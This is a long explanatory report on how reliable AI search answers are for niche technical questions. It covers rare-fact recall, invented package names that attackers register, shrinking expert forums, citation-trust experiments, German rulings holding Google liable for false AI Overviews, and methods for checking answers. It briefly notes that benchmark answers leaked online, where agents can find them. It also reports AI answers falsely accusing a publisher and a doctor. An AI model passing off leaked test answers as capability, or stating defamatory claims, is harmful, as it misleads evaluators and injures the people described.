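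Current systems read many pages instead of one paragraph, so the percentages are out of date. But the pattern still matters for a question about a little-known pump, because a model that knows little about it relies more on search and is less able to spot a bad page.

### Does the pattern hold for current models?

Current models remember far more, but they still do worse on rare facts than on common ones. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without web search. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they first gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question. They then asked about the fact in four other ways, and counted the model as knowing it only if all four answers were correct.

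GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without "thinking", the developers' term for working through a problem before answering, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. The next table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for the most-read and least-read fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-read pages | Least-read pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts it had stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
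| Stored facts it could recall | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain in recall from thinking | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

Letting models think before answering cut the gap in recall from about 21 points to 12.5. A model may therefore have stored the right figure but still give a wrong one in a quick reply. This matters for tools that often answer without searching, such as GPT-5.3-chat.

These results probably overstate how well the models do on niche questions. Calderon and colleagues note that Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent, and even a little-read article covers something an editor thought worth describing. Many technical details, such as the torque settings of most pumps, don't appear there at all.

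Some models seem to become more cautious about obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divides subjects into three popularity groups by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them. GPT-5.4 gave 34% of the expected facts for the least popular group and 47% for the most popular, but more of what it gave was right for the least popular group (69%, compared with 62%). DeepSeek V3.2 also gave fewer of the expected facts for the least popular group, and less of what it gave was right (37%, compared with 48%). So whether an answer about an obscure subject is short or wrong may depend on the model.

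Adding retrieval doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about pictures by looking things up in Wikipedia and Wikidata. Its accuracy was 74.3% for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more than 10,000 views a month and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. In 26% of the 1,200 failures that the researchers sorted by hand, the collection had nothing on the subject. In 12%, the system missed a page that was there, and in only 8% did it find the right page but answer wrongly. The open web covers far more than Wikipedia, so a web search should run into missing subjects less often.

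The search software can also be weak on rare names. Many retrieval systems learn from examples how to compare the meaning of a question with the meaning of a page. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes earlier work in which such systems did much worse than keyword matching on simple questions about named things, because their training carried over mainly to common names. Keyword search also did better on the least popular subjects in the test by Mallen and colleagues. Part numbers are likely to be especially difficult, since "P40-B" and "P40-A" mean nearly the same thing without specific knowledge of the pump.

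Sometimes the right page exists but the AI tool can't read it. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) examines how AI agents answer questions about businesses. When an agent could easily use a business's website, 78% of the answer came from the business's own pages and 12% from web search. When it couldn't, the shares were 58% and 25%. So if a manufacturer publishes its manual only as a scanned image or behind a login, an AI tool may take the torque figure from a parts shop's blog instead. The study compares different businesses, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

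None of these tests ran a commercial AI search product on matched questions about common and rare equipment. The large study of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which are close to the opposite of niche questions. The evidence supports a gap in reliability between common and rare subjects, but it doesn't show how large that gap is in the products people use.

### What programming shows about errors in use

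Some of the clearest evidence on practical advice comes from programming, because researchers can check parts of an answer against facts about software. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% too wordy. Participants in a separate part of the study preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time and overlooked the errors in them 39% of the time. ChatGPT has changed so much since then that the 52% figure is a poor guide to its current accuracy. The difficulty people had in noticing errors by reading depends less on the model's age.

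Programmers build software from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In a study published in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models.

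Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, and checked the names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Invented share of packages mentioned |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

The best commercial model in the older study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.6%, so the newer commercial models had made little or no progress on this problem. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did far better than the older open models. All five models invented the same 104 names. Churilov suggests that tutorials that call a package by an informal name may have taught every model the same mistake. In that case, asking a second chatbot would not reveal the error.

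These rates describe models without search and don't separate little-used packages from common ones. GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting. An agent that looks up each name in the registry could avoid most of these mistakes, but Churilov tested no agents. Some of the JavaScript names may have come from correct code, because he discounted module names inside real packages only for Python.

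When a model invents a package name, installation usually fails with a "not found" error. An invented name is more dangerous if it belongs to an existing package, because the installation succeeds and the programmer gets the wrong code without warning. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) ran coding models on their own computers and looked for suspicious package names. Half of the names their software flagged were already in the Python registry, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

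Attackers can also register an invented package name and wait for people to install it. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, at least one of them with malicious code. At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had previously hosted malicious code, which the registries had since removed.

A workshop has no equivalent of a software installer that rejects a bad instruction. A wrong torque setting may do no visible damage until the pump has run for weeks, and the engineer may never connect the leak with the AI answer. People seldom correct such mistakes online, so later models and searches usually have no correction to draw on.

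Models have also been tested much less outside programming. *SuperGPQA*, which tests graduate-level knowledge in 285 disciplines, responds to this gap and describes light industry, agriculture and service work as "inadequately evaluated". *LPFQA* (2025), by ByteDance and Peking University, is closer to everyday practice because its several hundred questions come from professional forums. ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) treats it as a measure of how reliably a model can find and combine rarely needed professional knowledge.

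A written test that can catch a wrong torque figure still won't catch a procedure that omits releasing the pressure first, unless the marking scheme includes that step. In a convincing test for repair, hardware or the skilled trades, researchers would ask AI search tools real questions, with the model and revision stated, and technicians would carry out the answers. None of these studies did this, and their scores can't be turned into an error rate for pump repairs.

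### Is the supply of expert answers shrinking?

Both model memory and web search depend on people writing down what they know. On Stack Overflow, the number of new questions has collapsed.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| Early 2014 | More than 200,000 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 |

The 2014 figure comes from Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* and the others from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. Techzine gave 3,862 for December 2025, perhaps because it counted before Stack Overflow removed some questions. Either way, the monthly number of questions fell by about 92% between December 2024 and July 2026.

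AI is unlikely to be the only cause of the decline in Stack Overflow questions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, and Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, notes that the peak came long before generative AI. As the archive grew, more programmers could presumably find an existing answer without asking. The decline sped up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*. Techzine attributes the recent drop to AI assistants built into programming tools. The timing fits that explanation well, but we can't tell from monthly totals how many of the missing questions went to an AI assistant and how many would have disappeared anyway.

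The fall in programming questions also doesn't show how much expertise has been lost. If most of the missing questions were simple ones that the archive had already answered, the web has lost little. Experts may also have moved their discussions to other sites. And we can't infer from programming questions what has happened on forums for pumps or boilers.

The risk is greatest for new versions. Old answers remain online, but an answer from 2019 can't cover a change made in 2026. When someone solves a new problem in a private chat, nobody else can find the solution or correct it. If this happens often, the web will have plenty of good advice on older versions and very little on the current one, so an AI search answer will be likely to give advice for the wrong version.

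### What search agents can find

However, search agents have become very good at finding obscure information, and much of what looks like missing knowledge may be in a manual or an old forum thread that an ordinary search doesn't reach.

BrowseComp measures this ability with 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but hard to find by matching words (*FALCA*, 2026). An agent usually has to rephrase its searches, combine evidence from several pages and reject candidates that fit only some of the clues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 77.9%, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard.

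An agent with these abilities could plausibly find information that few people would spend hours looking for, such as a torque table in a foreign-language manual or a thread where someone calls the P40 by its old trade name.

The scores may somewhat overstate how well the agents search. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) warns that answers to the test have leaked into papers, blog posts and programming sites, where an agent can come across them.

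High scores also take more work than an ordinary chatbot reply, which usually involves only a few queries. Claude Opus 5 had a budget of 10 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. When OpenRouter compared search services in August 2026, the same model got the best result, 89.0%, with the largest search budget, 25 turns.

But more searching doesn't help if it fails to find the evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) tests four open models on BrowseComp questions using the live web. GLM 5.1 answered 64.0% correctly with about 65 searches and page visits per question, while DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 61.5% correctly with 81. In 68% to 88% of the errors, the agent had never found enough evidence to answer. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), two DeepSeek models also scored almost equally, although one averaged 22 searches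 and the other 14. If the revision B manual isn't online, even the best agent can't retrieve it, which leaves a data void.

### Why finding a fact differs from giving advice

A BrowseComp question contains enough clues to identify a single answer. These clues make the answer hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, a question might ask for the pump whose maker moved to Aarhus in the 1990s, changed its covers from bronze to plastic and later corrected a misprint in a manual. An agent that finds the wrong pump can notice that its maker never moved, and keep looking.

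The engineer's question about the cover screws identifies the pump only by name and revision. If a page gives 9 Nm for the P40 and doesn't mention revisions, nothing in the question rules it out. If the engineer forgets to mention the revision, two answers are correct, and the best reply is to ask which revision the pump is. A test in which every question has one right answer doesn't reward a model for asking.

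Practical questions also tend to start out vague, because people describe a noise or a leak before they know which part has failed. *Needle in the Web* (2025) reports that agents that handle complicated fact searches still struggle with vague ones. Most of the agents tested also did better on academic sources and Wikipedia than on everyday websites, where much practical advice appears.

After a tool finds the facts, it still has to turn them into instructions, in the right order and with the necessary warnings. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests whether web agents can organise what they find and present it, for example as slides. Most of the systems, including agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, completed almost none of the tasks. Comet, an AI browser, passed 61% to 83% of the individual steps, depending on how they were marked. Making slides is very different from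 repairing a pump, but both depend on getting a whole series of steps right. An engineer who has the correct torque and seal but the wrong tightening order can still end up with a leak.

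## Do people check the sources, and do citations help them judge?

People rarely open the pages that AI search answers cite. In March 2025, about one visit in 100 to a Google results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source. Experiments suggest that links make people trust an answer slightly more, even if the links are bad. There is much less evidence on whether links help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

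### How often do people open a cited page?

The best figures come from 900 US adults who let software record the web pages they visited during March 2025. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* first reported the figures, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the same data in more detail. The panel made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

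| What people did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining cases, people searched Google again or went to a site that was not among the links.

The 1% is probably a little low, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each AI Overview. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches. The links in an AI Overview change often, so they missed any clicks on sources that had gone by then. Some people may also have seen no sources, since a phone may not show any until the user taps "Show more".

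AI Overviews appear more often for long searches and questions, which could explain part of the difference in clicks on ordinary results. To account for this, Chapekis and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included the wording of the search and each person's habits. For a two-word search such as "Tarnby P40", its estimates imply about 47% lower odds of clicking a result when an AI Overview appeared. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, the odds were about 21% lower, although the estimates behind that figure are imprecise. People with practical questions may therefore change their habits less than the averages suggest.

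Pew's study can't prove that AI Overviews caused the difference, but an experiment can. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users. It found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%. Pew's drop from 15% to 8% is a larger relative fall, of 47%. The type of search may explain some of Pew's larger fall, but the two studies also covered different people and periods. The 38% figure covers ordinary results, so it doesn't show how often people opened the cited sources.

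### What clicks can't show

A reader who doesn't click may still have good reason to accept the answer, or may check it another way. Somebody looking up a film's running time loses little if the answer is wrong. The engineer with the fictional pump could compare the torque setting with a printed manual or ask a colleague, and neither check would appear in browsing data. Chapekis and colleagues counted anyone who left the browser for at least five seconds as ending their session, so this group could include people who were satisfied, gave up or were interrupted.

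A click also doesn't prove that the reader checked the answer. They may open a page to learn more, or see that it covers the right pump and close it without looking for the torque setting.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, came closer to observing people check sources. In March 2024 they paid 303 people recruited online to type ten questions of their own into a website, which returned answers of up to three sentences from ChatGPT. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations appeared as small numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address.

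People passed the mouse over a citation number to see the source's address in 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 42% looked at an address at least once. The share was 25% among those who saw one citation per answer and 58% among those who saw five, although people are also more likely to pass the mouse over one of five numbers by accident. Looking at an address takes much less effort than reading the page, so even this low rate overstates how often people checked the sources.

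### Do citations raise trust?

Participants in the same experiment rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain from one citation was less than a fifth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings varied. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures only weakly support this. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 saw random ones taken from other participants' questions. In their statistical model, a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points and a random one by 0.13. The margin of error on the second figure is roughly 0.2 points, and probably more, because they treated ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people.

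Much of the 0.27-point gap between relevant and random citations probably comes from chance differences between the groups. For about 90% of the answers, people never moved the mouse over a citation number, so they couldn't know where the link led. The few answers they did check could hardly have lowered the average by that much.

People who looked at a random address may have noticed that something was wrong, because their ratings averaged 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. But Ding and colleagues think that people checked mainly when they already distrusted an answer, so the random address may not have caused the low ratings. After seeing a random address, people trusted the next few answers about as much as before.

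A larger experiment gives better evidence that bad links raise trust. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 people representative of US adults and published their analysis plan in advance. Participants read results for nine questions on public affairs, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, but the researchers told some participants that it was an ordinary search result. Other groups saw the AI answer with an added feature, such as clickable references.

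References raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it, and broken or invented references did so as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and those who had not worked in technology. But when Li and Aral analysed the nine questions separately, references clearly raised trust for only three: inflation policy, jobs lost to AI and civilian oversight of the police. In a sample this large, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so the result doesn't mean that a few links would persuade a sceptical reader.

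Participants trusted the same text slightly less when they believed that AI had written it, but this result did not hold up in one of Li and Aral's additional checks. They also warn that people may react differently to everyday questions, such as how to fix things at home. Someone about to tighten a screw has a more immediate reason to doubt a number than a survey participant reading about tax policy.

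### Does more trust mean better judgement?

Neither experiment shows that citations made people believe false answers. Li and Aral used the same text with good and bad references, so participants who trusted both versions equally may have judged the text correctly and misjudged only the links. Ding and colleagues did not grade the answers for accuracy.

Citations improve judgement only if they raise trust more in right answers than in wrong ones. For example, if a reader accepts 70% of an AI tool's answers without citations and 90% with them, and these rates are the same for right and wrong answers, the citations haven't improved the reader's judgement.

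| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without links | 63 | 7 |
| With links | 81 | 9 |

The reader is no better at spotting mistakes, but accepts 18 more right answers and only two more wrong ones. This helps the reader if the mistakes are harmless, but not if each one does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, as a mistake that cracks a pump cover might.

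Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested judgement more directly in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 online workers to decide whether claims were true, and compared the help they got from a search engine with that from a language model that assessed each claim and explained its verdict. The model's explanations helped when they were right, but people relied on them too much when they were wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages, especially when a mistake could be serious.

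The models have improved a lot since 2023, so wrong explanations are probably less common, but that does not make the remaining ones easier to recognise. Readers who meet fewer mistakes may also have less reason to look for them.

Some evidence favours citations. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answer than people who saw the same AI text without them. Links also let people check the answer, even if few people do. But the usefulness ratings in Liu and colleagues' 2023 test showed that people don't necessarily prefer the answers with the best citations.

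Another approach is to show how confident the model is. In one of Li and Aral's groups, orange marked passages where the model had low confidence, and some answers also used green for high confidence. Both versions lowered trust in the answer, orange alone more so. The highlighting also reduced clicks and the time people spent on the answer, so it did not send them to the sources.

Lower trust could be an improvement if people had trusted the answers too much. But the participants rated each answer as a whole, so we can't tell whether they doubted the orange passages and still trusted the green ones. A useful signal would lead the engineer to doubt the torque setting but still trust a correct instruction to replace the seal. A better experiment would use both right and wrong answers, with good and bad links for each, and measure how often people made the right decision.

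### Can readers be expected to follow the links?

AI search displays links that are easy to open, so it is reasonable to say that readers who ignore them accept the risk when the question matters to them, such as the right torque for a pump already on the bench. This defence of AI search is much less reasonable as a rule for every answer. Liu and colleagues' paid workers took about four minutes to judge one answer with its citations, so checking ten answers a day would take 40 minutes, which is time people largely use AI search to save.

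Google used this argument in a German court. On 28 May 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) held the company directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews.

The case involved a publishing group in Munich and one of its subsidiaries. In January 2026, a search for the name of the group's online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began by answering yes. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word for "scam". The overview linked the publishers to unrelated companies and accused them of luring customers into subscription traps. Its first source was a law firm's warning about another business, which did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, but a similar text appeared on 10 February.

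Google argued that sensible readers can see from the links that an AI Overview summarises other people's pages, can check those pages, and know not to trust AI text blindly. The court accepted that readers may be able to check, but ruled that this does not excuse a false statement. German courts already apply the same principle to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The judges found that the AI Overview made sense without the linked pages and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users ordinarily had no reason to check it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

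The judges treated the text as Google's own statement because the AI had organised the material in its own words and made connections that were not in any of the linked pages. They thought Google itself could have checked the overview against those pages. If Google were not responsible, the publishers might have had nobody to hold to account, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims.

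The court issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google said that the vast majority of AI Overviews were accurate and that it would appeal, so the ruling was not yet final (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). It called the errors in the case "specific and narrow" (Reuters, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

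A Berlin court took a different view of readers four days after the Munich judgment. In a trademark case about AI answers that listed cheap imitations of well-known perfumes, LG Berlin II (2026) found that a reasonably attentive user understands that the AI is summarising search results. The court based this partly on the many links in the text. The two judgments don't directly conflict, because the Berlin court was deciding whether the search company had used the trademarks in its own marketing, not whether it had published something false.

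Both courts could be right about readers, who may know that an AI Overview summarises other pages and still not open them. The judges considered what a sensible user would understand, and Pew recorded users' actual behaviour. The 1% click rate supports the Munich court's view that few people check the sources, but it doesn't establish who should be responsible when they don't.

The argument about links also leaves out the people an answer describes, who can't make strangers check it. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a later case in which answers from Google's AI Mode confused a doctor with another former professor and falsely attributed a criminal conviction to the doctor. He reported the mistake to Google on the day he learned of it, in August 2026, but Google declined to act. A court in Aachen then issued an injunction against the false answers.

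## How can a user verify an answer to a niche technical question?

The best way to check an answer to a niche technical question is to compare its most important claims with the manufacturer's or developer's documentation, then try the answer in a way that is easy to undo. This often takes only minutes, because most sentences in an answer don't affect what the user does next. Asking the same AI again, or a different one, is quicker but may repeat the mistake. Because so few people open even one cited page, the first steps have to take very little effort.

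### An answer with two mistakes

The Raspberry Pi 5 is a small computer, sold as a bare circuit board, that hobbyists and engineers build into their own devices. Its clock can keep time with the power off if the user adds a backup battery. Suppose someone whose board runs the Bookworm release of Raspberry Pi OS, the maker's operating system, asks an AI search tool how to make the board charge this battery. The answer below is a constructed example, not the output of a real tool.

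> Adding the line `dtparam=rtc_bbat_vchg=3000000` to `/boot/config.txt` charges the battery at 3 volts. Any CR2032 coin cell with a matching plug will work.

The first sentence links to Raspberry Pi's own documentation for the clock and is correct. The second links to a tutorial from 2021 and was true of earlier releases of the operating system. The third also links to Raspberry Pi's documentation, which does not support it.

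The table lists the checks by how long they take, though the times are rough guesses. The user can stop as soon as the question is settled.

| Step | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the claims on which the action depends | Under a minute |
| Open the link and find the exact passage | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Match the version, model, date and conditions | A few minutes |
| Trace the claim to a manual, standard, datasheet, source code or statement by the software's maintainer | 5 to 20 minutes |
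| Look for a source that did not copy the first | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Test the answer in a way that is easy to undo | Minutes to hours |
| Ask somebody who has done the job | Hours to days |

### Checking the links

All three claims affect what the user does, so all three need checking. If the answer had also explained who designed the clock, the user could have ignored that part.

The urlhealth tool described earlier can automatically check whether a link opens, but a working link proves very little, so the user needs to find the relevant passage. Searching the documentation page for `rtc_bbat_vchg` finds the same line, with the same number, so the page supports the first claim.

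For the third claim, it's better to search for "battery" than for "CR2032", because a page can rule out a product without naming it. Raspberry Pi recommends a rechargeable lithium manganese cell. It advises against non-rechargeable lithium cells, which include the CR2032, and warns users not to fit lithium-ion cells. The link goes to the right page, but the page contradicts the claim.

The second claim passes this test, because the tutorial does give `/boot/config.txt`, but it fails on the date. The tutorial is from 2021, and the Raspberry Pi 5 and Bookworm both came out in 2023. Bookworm moved the settings file to `/boot/firmware/config.txt`, and a line added at the old location has no effect. Someone who opens the old file will usually find a notice about the move, but someone who adds the line with a command, without opening the file, wouldn't see it. The clock would then seem to work,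 because a new battery holds some charge and the clock uses very little. It might not lose the time for months.

The conditions under which advice works matter as much as the versions it applies to. An honest forum post might report that a CR2032 works on a Raspberry Pi 5, because the battery can run the clock for a while with charging off, which is the default. The advice becomes dangerous only when someone combines it with the line that turns charging on, which also came from real experience but had never been tried with a CR2032.

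### Tracing the claim and testing it

AI search tools often link to a page about a document instead of the document itself. Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes a class exercise about a study that seemed to show chocolate improves memory. Students had to go from the AI answer to a news site and from there to the journal article. The article's highlights mentioned flavanols, a group of compounds found in cocoa, but did not mention chocolate. For a technical question, the same route may lead from a tutorial to the manual, or from a parts shop to the manufacturer's datasheet.

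Verifying an answer about software can lead to the source code. Raspberry Pi, for example, publishes a list of hardware settings with its version of Linux. According to the entry for `rtc_bbat_vchg`, which sets the charging voltage for the clock's backup battery, the number is in microvolts, so 3000000 means 3 volts. The charger stays off if the setting is missing or zero. The entry also lists the setting as only for boards with the Raspberry Pi 5's processor, so a user with a Raspberry Pi 4 would learn that the advice doesn't apply.

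The list and the documentation come from the same company, so they could share a mistake. A battery manufacturer's datasheet for the CR2032 is a more independent source. Raspberry Pi advises against non-rechargeable cells because the clock would drain them quickly, whereas battery makers warn that charging one can make it leak or burst.

The first two claims are easy to test. With no battery connected, the user saves a copy of the settings file, adds the line and restarts the board. The value in the status file `charging_voltage` should then change from 0 to 3000000. If it is still 0, the line probably contains a typo or is in the wrong file. Restoring the saved copy and restarting the board undoes the change.

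The third claim has no such test. Connecting a CR2032 with the charger on might damage the cell or cause an injury, and a cell that still works after an hour may fail later. A user has to settle a claim like this from documents or by asking someone who knows the subject.

A forum where the manufacturer's engineers or the software's maintainers reply is a good place to ask if the user is still unsure. The question should include the exact model and release, the passage the user has already found and the result of any test. "Which battery have you used on a Raspberry Pi 5 with charging on, and for how long?" is better than "Is this right?" because the answer shows whether the person replying has done the job.

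### When to treat the answer as unknown

Some questions will remain open after a reasonable effort. The user should stop checking and treat the answer as unknown if neither the links nor the maker's documents contain the claim, if the user can't tell which version the advice is for, if two good sources disagree for no apparent reason, or if the only remaining test could do damage.

If the user has a coin cell whose marking has worn off, it could be a CR2032 or a rechargeable lithium-ion cell of the same size, and Raspberry Pi advises against both. No web page can identify that particular cell, so the user shouldn't fit it. The user can safely leave charging off and let the board set its clock from the internet until the recommended battery arrives.

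Setting a time limit before starting helps, because someone who keeps searching for a page that gives the answer they want will usually find one, particularly on a subject with a lot of search spam.

### What a second source adds

A second source is useful only if it could have disagreed. Take 100 AI search answers, each with a 70% chance of being right, so that about 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Suppose an independent source would agree with 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It agrees with 63 right answers and three wrong ones:

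> 63 ÷ (63 + 3) ≈ 95%

Agreement therefore raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to about 95%. The source disagrees with seven right answers and 27 wrong ones, so disagreement lowers the chance to about 21%.

A page that copied the same claim matches the answer whether the claim is right or wrong. If 70 of 100 answers are right, such pages match all 100, so a match leaves the chance that an answer is right at 70%. Often the user can't tell whether a page is a copy. If there is an even chance that it is, a match raises the figure to about 80%.

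| Second source that agrees | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent | 95% |
| Equally likely to be independent or a copy | 80% |
| A copy | 70% |

Ten tutorials that took the `/boot/config.txt` address from one old guide count as one source. Signs of copying include the same unusual phrase, order of steps or screenshot and, above all, the same mistake. Rewording can hide most of these signs, as it did from the software in the study of copied news. It is more useful to ask how the author could know the answer. A battery maker tests its own cells, and someone who posts a reading from their own board has measured it, but the author of a general buying guide may not have tested or measured anything.

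### Lateral reading and SIFT

Most research on checking web pages is about whether the publisher is reliable. The best-known method is lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page almost immediately and looking up its publisher in other sources.

Wineburg and McGrew watched ten professional fact checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford students judge live websites, then named the method in *Lateral Reading* (2017). In one task, the participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians was a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples.

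The researchers scored the participants' conclusions about each website from 0 to 2.

| Group | Average score, the College | Average score, the Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Every fact checker judged the Academy more reliable, while most students chose the College. The historians and students tended to stay on the website and were often misled by its official-looking logo and its domain name. One fact checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before looking the organisation up elsewhere.

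The study was small, and its tasks were about social and political issues. The Raspberry Pi user would quickly learn from lateral reading that the documentation comes from the manufacturer. Lateral reading would help less in noticing that an honest 2021 tutorial is out of date, because the user would find nothing wrong with its author.

People can learn the method, at least to some extent. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes a randomised trial with about 500 high-school students in one US school district. Half of them had six 50-minute lessons. By the end of the term, those students' scores on a test of spotting dubious websites had doubled, but only to half the possible points.

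*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 studies of ways to teach people to judge sources, with a total of 17,120 participants. Training raised scores by an average of 0.42 standard deviations, a moderate improvement. Lateral reading had the largest average effect (0.55), but its margin of error overlapped with those of the other three approaches. Results varied so much that a new study of lateral reading could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one. Across all four approaches, training changed how people searched (0.51) more than it improved their judgements of credibility (0.29).

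SIFT is a short routine for lateral reading. In the original version, *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019), the reader stops, investigates the source, finds better coverage and traces the claim to its original context. Caulfield has since drafted a version for people who search with AI, *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*. The user enters the claim into the AI tool without worrying about the wording, asks about the evidence, asks for better sources, and then opens the links to check whether the tool described them accurately.

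The revision puts less emphasis on checking who shared a claim. Caulfield argues that most people now see claims in social media posts with no link to a source, so investigating the person who posted them is often a waste of time. He calls the new version a draft and has not been able to test it in classrooms.

He has some informal evidence for the second move. *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* describes more than a thousand tests of Google's AI Mode, graded by software he built himself. Almost any neutral follow-up question improved the answer on average, and asking for the evidence for and against a claim helped most. He also told NPR that asking a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question usually gets a better response. The second answer still needs checking, though. He published no scores, and he was working with Google on its teaching materials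 at the time.

A good way to follow up on a technical question is to ask for the missing details, for example, "Which official document gives this setting, and for which release?" That question might have led the tool to the settings file's new address.

### When there are few other pages

Lateral reading requires other pages to check against. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* explains that students need to assemble a collection of documents to judge credibility and confirm facts. The Raspberry Pi is popular enough to have such a collection, but for an uncommon pump it may be one manual and a forum thread, so some of the lateral reading moves have to change.

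Stopping matters more, because a bad page may still be uncorrected. The user can still investigate the source, but a small manufacturer or a forum member is unlikely to have a Wikipedia article. The user can instead check whether a website belongs to the company that makes the product, whether a poster is listed as a maintainer of the code, and whether the poster's other answers contain details that are easy to confirm.

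Finding better coverage is the move most likely to fail. Searching for the exact part number, file name or error message instead of the whole question sometimes helps. Searching under old trade names or in other languages can also turn up a manual. If nothing appears, the user has learned little about whether the claim is true, since a correct fact about a rare product may well be on only one page. Any time left is better spent tracing the claim to an original document and running a safe test.

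Close reading also becomes more useful. According to Caulfield, older checklists told readers to examine a page closely because further information used to be hard to get. It is no longer hard to get for many popular subjects, but it still is for rare equipment. The model number, revision, date and units deserve close reading, because a professional-looking design doesn't help tell one version of a product from another.

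### Asking for an exact quotation

A user can ask the AI tool for the exact sentence that supports a claim and then search the linked page for it, which saves time with a long manual. If the sentence is there, the user should read the paragraphs around it, because it may come from a section on a different product model. If it isn't, the tool may have paraphrased a real passage or invented one, and the user has to read through the page to find the fact. The search can also fail if the manual is scanned or the page is in another language.

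The small models that Yeginbergen and colleagues tested were poor at choosing the right passages, so a quotation is weak evidence until someone has checked it against the source. A reference that a model gives from memory is no better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access and found that only about half of the laws and other legal sources the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong sources or did not exist.

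### Repeating the question

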